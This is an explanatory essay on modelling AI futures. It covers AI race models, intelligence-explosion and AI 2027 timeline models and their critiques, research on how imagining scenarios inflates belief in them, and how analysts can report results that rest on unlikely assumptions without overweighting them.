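The best-known model of this kind is from *Racing to the precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precautions, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus s wins. Its AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 1, a team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

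The model looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader wins with precautions s, the runner-up can expect (1 − e) × s. To overtake, the runner-up would have to cut its own precautions to just under s − Δ, which would then be its chance of success. This isn't worth doing as long as s − Δ is no greater than (1 − e) × s. The leader can therefore stay in front with precautions of up to

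s = Δ / e

or with full precautions if Δ is larger than e. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, precautions are only 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity doubles the precautions and reduces the chance of disaster to 40%.

If teams know only their own capability, c, the equilibrium precautions are c / (1 + (n − 1)e), where n is the number of teams. If they don't know even that, every team chooses μ / (ne). Both formulas have a maximum of 1. Averaging over the possible capabilities gives these chances of disaster when e is 1:

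| Teams | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

In the model, having more teams or more information makes the race more dangerous. When two teams have a wide range of possible capabilities, letting each see the other's raises the chance of disaster from 8% to 23%. Teams that discover they are nearly level cut their precautions to almost nothing. Teams that can't see each other's capabilities don't know when the race is close, so they can't react in this way. If this holds in reality, openness between AI developers could be harmful.

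The result does not always hold, even within the model. With two teams, a μ of 1 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 56% when each team knows only its own capability, but 42% when both teams know both capabilities. The chance is still lowest, at 0%, when neither team knows either capability, but teams usually have some idea of how capable they are. For such teams, learning about a rival's capability can reduce the danger as well as increase it.

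In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager replaced a convenient assumption in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. In their version, a lead only improves a team's chances, by an amount the modeller can vary. They found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead improves those chances more. They also found that teams cut corners when they learn they are close, but compete less fiercely when they learn they are far apart. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's warning about information therefore holds only for some races, mainly close ones.

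*To Regulate or Not* (2020), by The Anh Han and colleagues, drops the assumption that teams make a single, perfectly calculated choice. Instead, teams develop AI over many rounds and tend to copy whichever behaviour has been successful. If the prize is close, teams that ignore safety win, which harms society. If it is far away, society would benefit under some conditions from teams taking more risks. The link between racing and danger therefore holds up best when teams think the prize is close.

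All three models assume that precautions slow a team down. If precautions instead helped a team win by making its product more reliable, every team would choose full precautions and the danger from racing would disappear. Some safety work does help in this way, such as training on human feedback, which made language models more useful as well as better behaved. The three models apply only to precautions that slow a team down, and they can't show what share of safety work that is.

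### When research speeds up research

Many forecasts of very fast AI progress rely on a feedback loop in which better AI does AI research faster, which leads to still better AI. The simplest model of the loop keeps the number of computer chips fixed. Let S be the level of AI software and R the total research done so far, and suppose that

S = Rʳ

and that research proceeds at a speed proportional to S. The parameter r measures the returns to research. To double S, people and AI systems have to multiply R by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. But the software is also twice as good by then, so research goes twice as fast. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives the length of each doubling compared with the one before:

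2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

| r | Research needed for the next doubling | Time it takes | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.70 times as much | 0.85 times as long | 5.4 years |
| 1 | 2 times as much | The same | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 2.69 times as much | 1.35 times as long | 53 years |

When r is above 1, progress accelerates without any new chips, which researchers call a software intelligence explosion. When r is 1.3, software in the model becomes infinitely good in less than seven years. Real software can't, so the model must stop matching reality at some point before then, and nothing in it shows when.

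Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. At the bottom of that range each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the last, and at the top 0.6 times as long. The model of rapid progress behind *AI 2027* used values of 2.77 and 1.56 at different stages. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, released in December 2025, replaced these with an estimate of how quickly AI gets better at choosing and interpreting experiments. In its median case each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, which corresponds to an r of about 0.8, but doublings get faster in 38% of its runs.

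Better data may not narrow this range quickly. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) explains that existing estimates measure how efficiently companies train AI, but the efficiency of running it also matters and might respond differently to research. The estimates also come from years when computing power grew very fast, and some advances work well only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when computing power is plentiful but fairly small ones when it is scarce. Suppose someone measures r as 1.2, but a quarter of the improvement (on a logarithmic scale) came from having more chips. The true value is then 0.9, which implies that progress would gradually slow instead of exploding.

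The simple model also assumes that AI researchers can keep making progress without more chips for their experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) replaces this assumption with a parameter for how easily research labour can substitute for computing power. Let λ be the returns to more research effort at any one time, and φ the extent to which past progress makes further progress easier. The simple model's r is λ / (1 − φ), so a λ of 0.8 and a φ of 0.3 give an r of 1.14, enough for an explosion. This holds if labour substitutes easily for computing power. In the borderline case between easy and difficult substitution, computing power's share of research reduces λ, and a share of one half is enough to prevent the explosion. If substitution is difficult, an explosion requires φ to be above 1, in which case human researchers could have caused one without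 AI.

The same paper tried to measure how easily labour substitutes for computing power, using data from four leading AI companies. The result depended on a modelling choice. One version of the calculation implied that substitution was easy, but another, which allowed for the growing size of the experiments needed at the frontier, implied that it was hard.

Another simplifying assumption is that AI does all the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) instead assumes that people still have to do some of it. The speed-up then depends on whichever is slower, the growth of effective computing power or the decline in the share of tasks that only people can do. Very efficient AI would not cause an explosion if a few human tasks kept delaying the research. There is still a threshold under all these changes, but nobody can yet establish which side of it the world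 is on.

### What fixed the date in the *AI 2027* models?

Two numerical models published with *AI 2027* forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task a leading company's best engineers can, only much faster and more cheaply. The simpler model extended METR's measurements of time horizons. An AI has an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes if it succeeds on 80% of tasks that take skilled people 15 minutes.

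In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of these models. The main target was the assumption, to which the forecasters gave a weight of about 45%, that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes t months and each one takes d times as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings take only

t + td + td² + … = t / (1 − d)

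months. With the model's central values of 4.5 months and 0.9, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, wherever it starts. The forecasters disagreed about how long a task a superhuman coder must be able to handle. One had a median of six weeks and another of ten years, but on an accelerating curve this hardly matters. Ignoring any help that AI gives to research, the times from a 15-minute start are:

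| Each doubling takes | To six weeks of work (10 doublings) | To eight years of work (16 doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| As long as the last | 45 months | 72 months |
| 5% less time | 36 months | 50 months |
| 10% less time | 29 months | 37 months |

Making the task more than 60 times as long adds 27 months if progress is steady, but only eight if it accelerates by 10% per doubling. With the same acceleration, an AI that starts with a time horizon of 15 nanoseconds needs 46 doublings instead of ten to reach six weeks, but gets there only about 15 months later.

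Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* that the doubling time should depend on how capable AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting point should also lengthen the first doubling. This does solve the problem with starting at nanoseconds. If the curve is extended backwards from 15 minutes, each earlier doubling takes longer, and the extra 36 add more than 160 years.

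But the reply does not establish that the curve bends, or by how much. Lifland's main argument is that an AI better than people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so growth must eventually become faster than exponential. He adds that long tasks depend on similar skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that masters them for one long task should soon manage longer ones. These are reasonable arguments for expecting a bend at some point, but they don't show that it has begun, and Lifland's own intuition placed most of it at tasks lasting weeks or months. The data could not settle the matter either. titotal fitted two curves to METR's measurements about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months. Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that people can draw many different lines through the data.

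The model also assumed, less visibly, that AI would speed up research, so progress accelerated even in the runs labelled "exponential". The forecasters put the speed-up at 1.1 times at the start and 8.5 times when the superhuman coder arrived. A programming error made it about 3.1 halfway through, instead of the intended 1.9. When titotal ran the model backwards, it implied that research in 2022 was slower with AI than it would have been without it. Correcting the programming error alone delayed the median by nine months. After all the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, the median using Lifland's estimates moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

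The more complicated model relied heavily on the forecasters' judgement. It appeared to start from a curve fitted to AI systems' scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but titotal found that the forecasters had entered their own dates instead of the dates the curve gave. The forecasters replied that the curve had informed their estimates. They also clarified their description and largely agreed that this part of the model served no purpose.

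titotal concluded that people should not base life decisions on such models. Lifland and Kokotajlo answered that people have to decide anyway. Someone choosing whether to spend years at law school is relying on some view of when AI will transform the job market, even if they never put a number on it. In their opinion, intuition combined with a model is better than intuition alone. This is a good reason to build models and publish them, and critics could find the errors only because the code was public. But it supports using the models as one input among several. A reader who took August 2027 from the original model would have been relying partly on a programming error.

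### What the December 2025 model changed

The AI Futures Model still extends METR's trend, but treats research differently. With every parameter at Lifland's median, the old model's accelerating version had predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027. The new one predicted December 2031. AI Futures Project attributes the five years to four changes:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before the milestone | About 2 years |
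| Slower growth in computing power and staff | About 1 year |
| Including the computing power that experiments need | About 1 year |
| Other new parameter values | About 1 year |

In their old model, the forecasters assumed without realising it that doubling the speed of research would double the rate of software progress forever, as if improvements never became harder to find. Overall, better modelling changed their forecasts more than new evidence about AI did.

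The assumed shape of the curve still affects the forecast. Kokotajlo found that replacing the accelerating trend with a steady one would delay the full automation of coding by five years, to 2034. A steady trend with the faster doubling time of recent years, about four months, gave 2030 instead. The forecasts moved earlier again in April 2026, partly because measured progress was faster and partly because Kokotajlo changed his judgement. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* explains that a new model from Anthropic impressed him so much that he reduced the time horizon he thought necessary for automating coding from three years to one.

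### Why median inputs don't give the median date

Forecasters usually run such a model thousands of times, drawing each parameter at random from a range, and report the median of the results. Sometimes they also report a single run with every parameter at its median. AI Futures Project warns that the two methods can give significantly different dates.

The result of running a model with median inputs can differ from the median outcome. Suppose a project has two consecutive stages, each equally likely to take one, two or nine years. The median for each stage is two years, so a run with median inputs takes four. But the nine equally likely combinations have totals of 2, 3, 3, 4, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 18 years, so the median total is ten years. The run with median inputs is shorter because it includes no delays, while a delay in either stage is enough to make the whole project late.

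Median inputs can also produce an estimate that is too long. If the two stages were alternative methods and only one had to succeed, median inputs would still give two years. But there is a 5 in 9 chance that at least one takes a single year, so the true median is one year. An AI model can contain both structures, because progress may need several things to go well but may also have several routes.

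A median run can also hide effects that appear only past a threshold. In the median run of the December 2025 model, improvements in AI's research judgement alone never produce an accelerating series of doublings, but they do in 38% of all runs, so looking only at the median run would miss the possibility that matters most. When a model mixes different curves, a single run can also use only one of them. With median inputs, the original *AI 2027* model gave January 2027 on the accelerating curve and September 2028 on the steady one, while the median of all its runs was August 2027.

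### Does the result survive a different assumption?

Philosophers of science have long considered what people can learn from a model with assumptions known to be false. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), the biologist Richard Levins proposed studying the same problem with several models that simplify it in different ways, and trusting the results they share. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." His example was the prediction that species in an uncertain environment will evolve to live in a wide range of conditions, which followed from several quite different models.

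Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober argued in 1993 that agreement among false models proves nothing by itself, since the models might all share the same mistake. In *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* (2010), Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni gave a limited defence of checking for such agreement. They separated assumptions about the mechanism a model is meant to describe from those that only make the mathematics manageable. If a result remains when the modeller replaces the mathematical assumptions, it probably comes from the mechanism. The mechanism might still be absent from the real world, so this check doesn't replace evidence, but it shows which assumptions need evidence.

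Nancy Cartwright is more doubtful. Galileo rolled balls down smooth slopes to remove friction and see what gravity did by itself. In *Hunting Causes and Using Them* (2007), she argues that many unrealistic assumptions in economic models instead supply enough structure for the modeller to derive a result at all, so the result may depend on them. Getting the same result after replacing one convenient assumption with another is then weak reassurance, because the real world may resemble neither.

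The race models show both the value and the limits of the test. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager replaced the rule that the highest score always wins, which allowed them to show that the effect of information depends on how close the race is. But their model kept the assumption that precautions reduce speed, so the fact that it agrees with the original model about the danger of close races is not evidence for that assumption.

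In August 2026, the AI Futures Project tested its own forecast in this way. Instead of relying only on time horizons, it also estimated when AI would fully automate coding from AI companies' revenue and from how much AI speeds up their programmers. The simplest version of the second method uses three numbers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that full automation would correspond to a speed-up of 20 times. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. If AI made programmers only 4% faster, which Kokotajlo considered roughly a lower bound, full automation would take 44 months.

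All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement shows that the forecast no longer depends on the disputed link between time horizons and full automation. It is weaker evidence for the date itself, because the full versions share their assumptions about computing power and about how AI speeds up research. The same few people also chose the parameters. They tried to do so without looking at the results first, but acknowledged that they might have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen the simple version's output before choosing some of his.

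Because the three methods share assumptions, their agreement adds limited evidence. If each method were typically wrong by two years for unrelated reasons, their average would typically be wrong by about 1.2 years, but if all the error came from something they had in common, the average would still be wrong by two. A separate model from a different group, with its own equations for the feedback loop, would test the result better than a fourth way of fitting the same model.

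## Does studying an unlikely scenario make people believe it?

Often it does, at least in the short term. Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that people who imagine or explain a possible event usually come to think it more likely, even when they learn nothing new about it. This is a problem for analysts who use informative assumptions, because they may spend months on a case they chose for reasons other than its probability. The size of the effect depends on the person, the wording of the question and whether the person also considers other outcomes.

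### Imagining and explaining an event

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates to imagine, before the 1976 US presidential election, that either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford had won. Those who imagined a Carter victory gave him a better chance of winning than did those who imagined a Ford victory. Both groups had lived through the same campaign, so the difference probably came from what they imagined.

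In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that was a recent champion. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups made similar predictions about how many games it would win. In both experiments, Carroll asked some students to explain the event as well as imagine it, which made no difference. He concluded that people judge an event more likely when it comes to mind easily.

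If Carroll was right, imagining an event that is hard to picture should make it seem less likely. The psychologist Robert Cialdini and others tested this by telling students about an invented disease. Students who imagined catching it with familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, thought they were more likely to get it. Those who imagined vague symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to get it than students who had imagined nothing. People may therefore find a vivid scenario more believable than an equally probable one that is hard to picture.

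Imagining something can also affect what people do. In *Self-Relevant Scenarios as Mediators of Likelihood Estimates and Compliance* (1982), Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter found that people who imagined being arrested, or winning a contest, believed more strongly that it could happen to them. The researchers then went door to door in an American city, giving some residents information about cable television and asking others to imagine enjoying it. About 47% of those who had imagined it later subscribed, compared with about 20% of the others. The result is impressive because people spent their own money, but imagining cable television may have made them want it more, which would not explain why people come to believe in a disaster.

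Derek Koehler reviewed such experiments in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) and proposed a broader explanation than Carroll's. He suggested that to explain or imagine something, people temporarily treat it as true and ask how well it fits the evidence. This changes how they see the problem, interpret evidence and search for information, in ways that favor it over the alternatives. Koehler argued that any task that requires people to treat a hypothesis as true is enough to raise their confidence in it, and working with an informative assumption is such a task.

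Considering an alternative can weaken the effect. In *Multiple Explanation* (1995), Edward Hirt and Keith Markman found that people who explained a second possible outcome were less biased towards the first. The second outcome had to be plausible, but it did not have to be the opposite of the first. An analyst who has spent a month on a story about AI takeover might therefore benefit from writing a believable story in which AI does not take over. An alternative that nobody takes seriously would probably not help.

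### Detailed stories can seem likelier than simple ones

Adding a detail to a story can never make it more probable, because whenever the detailed version happens, the simpler version happens too. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people often judge the detailed version more probable anyway. At a forecasting conference in July 1982, they questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would then suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

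The invasion gave the analysts a reason for the break in relations, which made the break easier to believe. A well-written scenario likewise explains why each event leads to the next, so adding events can make it more convincing even though they make it less probable.

None of the analysts contradicted themselves, because each saw only one version. But many people make the same mistake when they see both versions. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% gave a higher figure for the combination, which is impossible. When the researchers asked another group how many men out of 100 fitted each description, only 25% made the mistake. Counting cases seems to help people notice that one set of men is part of the other.

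### Tetlock's scenario exercises

Most of these experiments used students, who may know little about the event. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied political experts instead. Over nearly 20 years he collected their forecasts, compared them with what happened, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He divided the experts into hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything, and foxes, who draw on many ideas and change their minds more readily. In Cato Unbound, Dan Gardner and Tetlock describe foxes as often happy to say "maybe". Foxes generally forecast better, but they did worse in one part of the research.

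Around the time of a referendum on independence for Quebec, Tetlock asked some of the experts to work through scenarios about whether Canada would break up. As Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, the exercise divided this basic question into many branches, which combined separatist election victories, referendum results, economic downturns and different levels of hostility. The probabilities the experts gave for the basic question had added up to 100%, but those they gave for the branches added up to 158% on average, and to 209% for foxes.

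A similar error appears with simpler questions. In a 1994 paper, Tversky and Koehler asked one group of students for the probability that a randomly chosen death was due to natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%. Listing the ways something can happen brings more of them to mind, and people don't lower their estimates for everything else to match. Tetlock wrote that, as the experts explored more specific possibilities, it became "increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus".

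It may seem easy to correct such answers by scaling them down until they add up to 100%. But this restores the original forecast only if the exercise has inflated every outcome equally. The totals after the exercise in this table match the experts' average, but the division between outcomes is invented:

| Outcome | Before the exercise | Sum of the branches | Scaled to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada stays together | 80% | 108% | 68% |
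| Canada breaks up | 20% | 50% | 32% |
| Total | 100% | 158% | 100% |

The corrected answers are consistent, but the estimated chance of a break-up is still more than 1.5 times what it was before. According to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review, *Expert Political Judgment*, probability estimates rose more for scenarios of change than for scenarios in which things stayed the same, and adding detail made the problem worse. That is worrying for studies of war or AI takeover, which consist almost entirely of detailed scenarios of change.

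The exercise affected experts on the subject more than people with only a general knowledge of politics, and foxes more than hedgehogs. The economist Bryan Caplan reports on Econlib (2006) that foxes who specialised in the topic were affected most. They probably knew enough to find a believable route to almost any outcome and were open-minded enough to take it seriously. When Tetlock pointed out the inconsistency, hedgehogs tended to return to their original forecasts, while foxes moved towards the probabilities they had given during the exercise. Collins writes that this reduced the foxes' accuracy to the hedgehogs' level.

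The loss of accuracy is less certain than the inconsistency. Probabilities that add up to 158% are wrong whatever happens to Canada, but the evidence on accuracy comes from only two subjects, Canada and the Japanese economy, and LeCompte calls it limited. Canada stayed together, so experts who had raised their estimates of the chance of a break-up scored worse. The separatists lost the 1995 referendum by only about one percentage point. If slightly more people had voted to separate, the same exercise might have looked like good preparation.

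### Can scenarios correct overconfidence?

Companies pay for scenario exercises because executives tend to be too sure of their forecasts. When people give a range for next year's oil price and say they are 90% sure of it, the price tends to fall outside the range much more than 10% of the time. Imagining a war or a financial crisis might persuade them to widen the range.

Schoemaker tested this idea in *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993). Two of his experiments measured how scenarios changed the width of people's ranges, and two measured whether their beliefs were consistent. He concluded that scenarios seem to help by using one bias to counter another. People find a detailed story more believable than they should, but that can help if they would otherwise ignore the possibility.

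Whether the two errors cancel out depends on a person's initial estimate. Suppose a crisis has a 10% chance, and reading a scenario makes people think it four times as likely. An executive who started at 2% would move to 8%, which is much closer to the truth. A colleague who started at the correct 10% would move to 40%. Scenarios should therefore do the most good for people who are too dismissive, but in Tetlock's exercises these were the people who resisted them.

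By the mid-2010s, only three published experiments had tested whether scenario planning affects managers' judgement, and all three used students. Two of them, Schoemaker's and a 1996 experiment by Kuhn and Sniezek, reached opposite conclusions about confidence.

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar, Tetlock and colleagues, 2014) reports a much larger test, run in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored. The researchers randomly assigned forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each kind of training took about 45 minutes. About 1,600 people then made forecasts over several months, and the researchers scored them on 85 questions.

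Scenario training made people more accurate, and probability training helped more. Scores measured error from 0 to 2, and someone who always answered 50% to yes-or-no questions would score 0.5. Among people working alone, first-week forecasts averaged 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. In the middle two weeks the averages were 0.40, 0.40 and 0.36, so scenario training no longer helped them much. The following year, Mellers and colleagues kept only the probability training.

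This is consistent with Tetlock's earlier results. The scenario training taught people to imagine more futures, but it also warned them not to overpredict change or let the probabilities of competing outcomes add up to more than 100%. These were the mistakes his experts had made. The tournament shows that scenarios with such warnings can improve forecasts, but it can't show how much each contributed.

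Scenarios can also help people judge the past. After an event, experts tend to remember their forecasts as better than they were, but LeCompte reports that they remembered more accurately after an exercise that took them back to the conditions of the time. When they imagined alternative histories instead, the probabilities they gave again added up to much more than 100%.

### Do AI scenarios change beliefs or policy views?

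Telling people that powerful AI will arrive soon seems to have little effect. In March 2024, Anil Menon of UC Merced and a colleague randomly assigned Americans to read that experts expected job-threatening AI in 2026, 2030 or 2060, or to read no date at all. The readers came to expect automation slightly sooner, but according to ScienceBlog their support for policies such as retraining hardly changed. The 2060 forecast made people worry more about losing jobs in the next ten years than the 2026 forecast did. The researchers suspected that many readers did not believe the 2026 date. A scenario may persuade people most easily when it is worrying but still seems possible to them.

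In three experiments at the University of Zurich, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that headlines about AI catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks without making them less concerned about present harms, Neuroscience News reports. More than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain read headlines about catastrophe, about present harms such as discrimination, or about AI's benefits. Most remained more worried about the present harms. But the participants read headlines rather than scenarios, and they could have become more concerned about catastrophe without thinking it more likely.

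Larger changes appeared after a public event at Harvard in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared 89 people's answers before and after a talk, a two-sided conversation and audience questions. Among those who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimate and none raised it. The median estimate after the event was 70%.

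This result calls for caution because nobody measured a comparison group that had not attended, Soares is one of the book's authors, and people who choose to spend an evening on this subject are not typical. The audience also heard arguments, so some may have had good reasons to change their minds. The question was about the risk from "unimpeded AI development", so the 70% is a conditional claim. Someone who expects governments to intervene could give that answer and still think the overall risk is much lower.

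A story may affect people more when it is about them. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system, described in *The As-If Machine*, that helps people write about their own lives in an imagined future. In one experiment, with 1,007 participants, one group used the system to write about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to science funding. In another, with 894 participants, the group wrote about a cyberattack on satellites. The researchers compared these groups with people who read an expert's story about the same issue and with people who used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

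In both experiments, writing a personal story made the risk feel closer than reading the expert's story did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. The effect on policy views was less consistent. Writing increased support for protecting satellites by 0.54 standard deviations compared with reading, but increased support for science funding by only 0.16. If the answers followed a bell curve, the average writer supported satellite security more than about 71% of readers did, and science funding more than about 56% did. The difference in support for science funding between people who wrote a personal story and people who wrote about something unrelated was too small to distinguish from chance.

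The satellite experiment is the better comparison, because both groups considered a satellite attack. In the science funding experiment, the readers' story was about a girl cured of cancer by a new treatment, so the two groups differed in subject as well as in whether they wrote or read. Ashkinaze and colleagues also measured how close a risk felt, which is different from its probability. A person can realise that a satellite failure would disrupt their commute without expecting one.

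The personal stories generally had larger effects on people who were less familiar with the issue, and the Harvard event also affected newcomers most. Tetlock found the reverse, that experts were more affected than people with general knowledge. The difference may depend on who supplied the details. Newcomers learn more than experts from a story supplied by other people, because experts have already heard most of it. But when people have to fill in the branches themselves, experts can supply many more convincing details. If so, experts are at more risk of being persuaded by scenarios they write than by scenarios they read, though no experiment described here compared the two directly.

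A scenario may also lead people to expect a response to the danger. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* asked 42 people how likely the United States and China were to cooperate on AI in each of four ways. About half had first imagined being the American president during an AI crisis with China. As the title suggests, those who had may have rated cooperation as more likely. But with about 21 people in each group, a difference smaller than roughly 0.6 standard deviations could easily be due to chance.

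### Which scenarios people hear about

Even if imagining a scenario did not make people believe it, they could get a distorted picture if news coverage favored dramatic cases. Suppose researchers publish 100 studies, ten of which use an extreme scenario. If journalists report on six of those ten and nine of the other 90, extreme scenarios make up 10% of the research but 40% of the coverage. Teaching readers to consider alternatives would not correct this, because they would still see the same skewed selection of studies.

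There is good evidence that the press favours dramatic events. In 1979, Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic compared coverage of causes of death in two American newspapers with official statistics. Diseases killed about 100 times as many people as murder, but the newspapers carried about three times as many articles about murder as about disease. Readers encourage this. In *Negativity Drives Online News Consumption* (2023), Claire Robertson and colleagues analysed experiments with some 105,000 headlines and found that each additional negative word in a headline of average length raised its click-through rate by 2.3%. Neither study was about scenarios, but editors choosing between climate or AI studies have the same kind of readers.

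The press also seems to prefer confident experts. LeCompte reports that in Tetlock's data, more overconfident forecasters tended to be more prominent in the media, and journalists sought out decisive hedgehogs more than hesitant foxes. This is only a correlation, and appearing on television might make people more confident. Either way, the public would hear too little from the experts most likely to say that a scenario is only one possibility.

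The evidence about academic publishers is less direct. Annie Franco, Neil Malhotra and Gabor Simonovits followed 221 social science experiments for a 2014 paper and found that experiments with strong results were about 40 percentage points more likely to be published than those that found no effect. The study measured selection for clear results, not for frightening assumptions. But an extreme assumption often produces a clearer result, as in climate models, so it could give a study an advantage even if editors had no preference for dramatic scenarios.

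The evidence about funders mostly concerns their motives. Conetta and Knight suspected that the Pentagon favoured open-ended threats because they protected its budget, and an organisation that works on a danger has an obvious reason to describe it vividly. But a funder may also choose severe cases for the sound reason that work on them can make more difference. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to compare the proposals funders rejected with those they accepted.

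Selection and misleading labels probably contributed more to some well-known misunderstandings than imagination did. Many people who called RCP8.5 "business as usual" had never pictured the crowded, coal-burning world it described. Reporters who misstated the forecasts behind *AI 2027* had mostly compared a mode with a median. Imagining alternatives would not have corrected either mistake.

### Effects on actual policy

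None of these experiments measured whether a scenario changed a law, a budget or a military plan. Most recorded what people said immediately afterwards, and opinions given in a survey may not last or affect what people do. The cable subscriptions in Gregory and colleagues' study are the clearest evidence of changed behaviour, but they were private purchases. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring political action in an experiment on beliefs about AI and jobs, with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They recorded which policies participants said they wanted and whether they signed real online petitions, which takes more effort than answering a survey question.

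Historical cases involve real decisions but lack a comparison group. In October 1983, President Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". Four years later he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated both countries' intermediate-range missiles. But he had already proposed eliminating those missiles in Europe in 1981, before he saw the film, so the film may not explain the treaty.

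## How should a result that rests on an unlikely assumption be reported?

A report on an unlikely case should state the case's probability next to the result and show how much the conclusion depends on that probability. Otherwise readers may assume the case is likely because it fills most of the report, as it usually will when the analyst chose it for being informative.

Suppose a government is considering an AI policy whose value depends on how fast AI progresses. An analyst studies three cases and spends most of the report on the fast one, where the policy matters most:

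| AI progress | Probability | Value of the policy | Probability × value | Share of the report | Share × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 5% | +100 | +5 | 60% | +60 |
| Medium | 25% | −10 | −2.5 | 30% | −3 |
| Slow | 70% | −5 | −3.5 | 10% | −0.5 |
| Total | 100% | | −1 | 100% | +56.5 |

The policy has an expected value of −1, so the government should narrowly reject it. A reader who weighted the cases by page count would value it at +56.5, even though every figure in the report was correct. Few readers would rely on page count alone, but even one who gave it 2% weight, and the true probabilities 98%, would favour the policy.

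Cutting the fast case to 5% of the pages would be a poor solution, because it is the hardest case to work out and has the most at stake. Its impact may justify giving it most of the effort, but its weight in the conclusion should not be based on that share of effort.

### Studying rare cases without overcounting them

Statisticians keep the two apart with a method called importance sampling. They deliberately simulate rare cases more often than those cases would occur, then multiply each result by

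true probability ÷ share of the sample

Suppose the analyst runs a model 100 times, with 60 fast runs, 30 medium and 10 slow. Each fast run then counts as 0.05/0.60, or one twelfth, of a run, each medium run as 0.83 and each slow run as seven. The fast runs contribute 60 × 100 ÷ 12 = 500, the medium runs −250 and the slow runs −350. The total is −100, or −1 per run, which is the correct answer.

The analyst could have got the same average by running the three cases in their true proportions, but with a larger margin of error. Suppose single runs typically differ from the average for their case by 60 when progress is fast, 6 when it is medium and 1 when it is slow. With five fast runs, 25 medium and 70 slow, the estimate would typically be off by about 1.4, which is larger than the size of the average being estimated (−1). With the 60–30–10 split, it would be off by about 0.5. Matching that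 accuracy with the true proportions would take nearly 700 runs.

Drawing futures at random can also leave out fast progress entirely. With a sample of 20, there is a 36% chance of this, and the policy would then seem to lose about 6.

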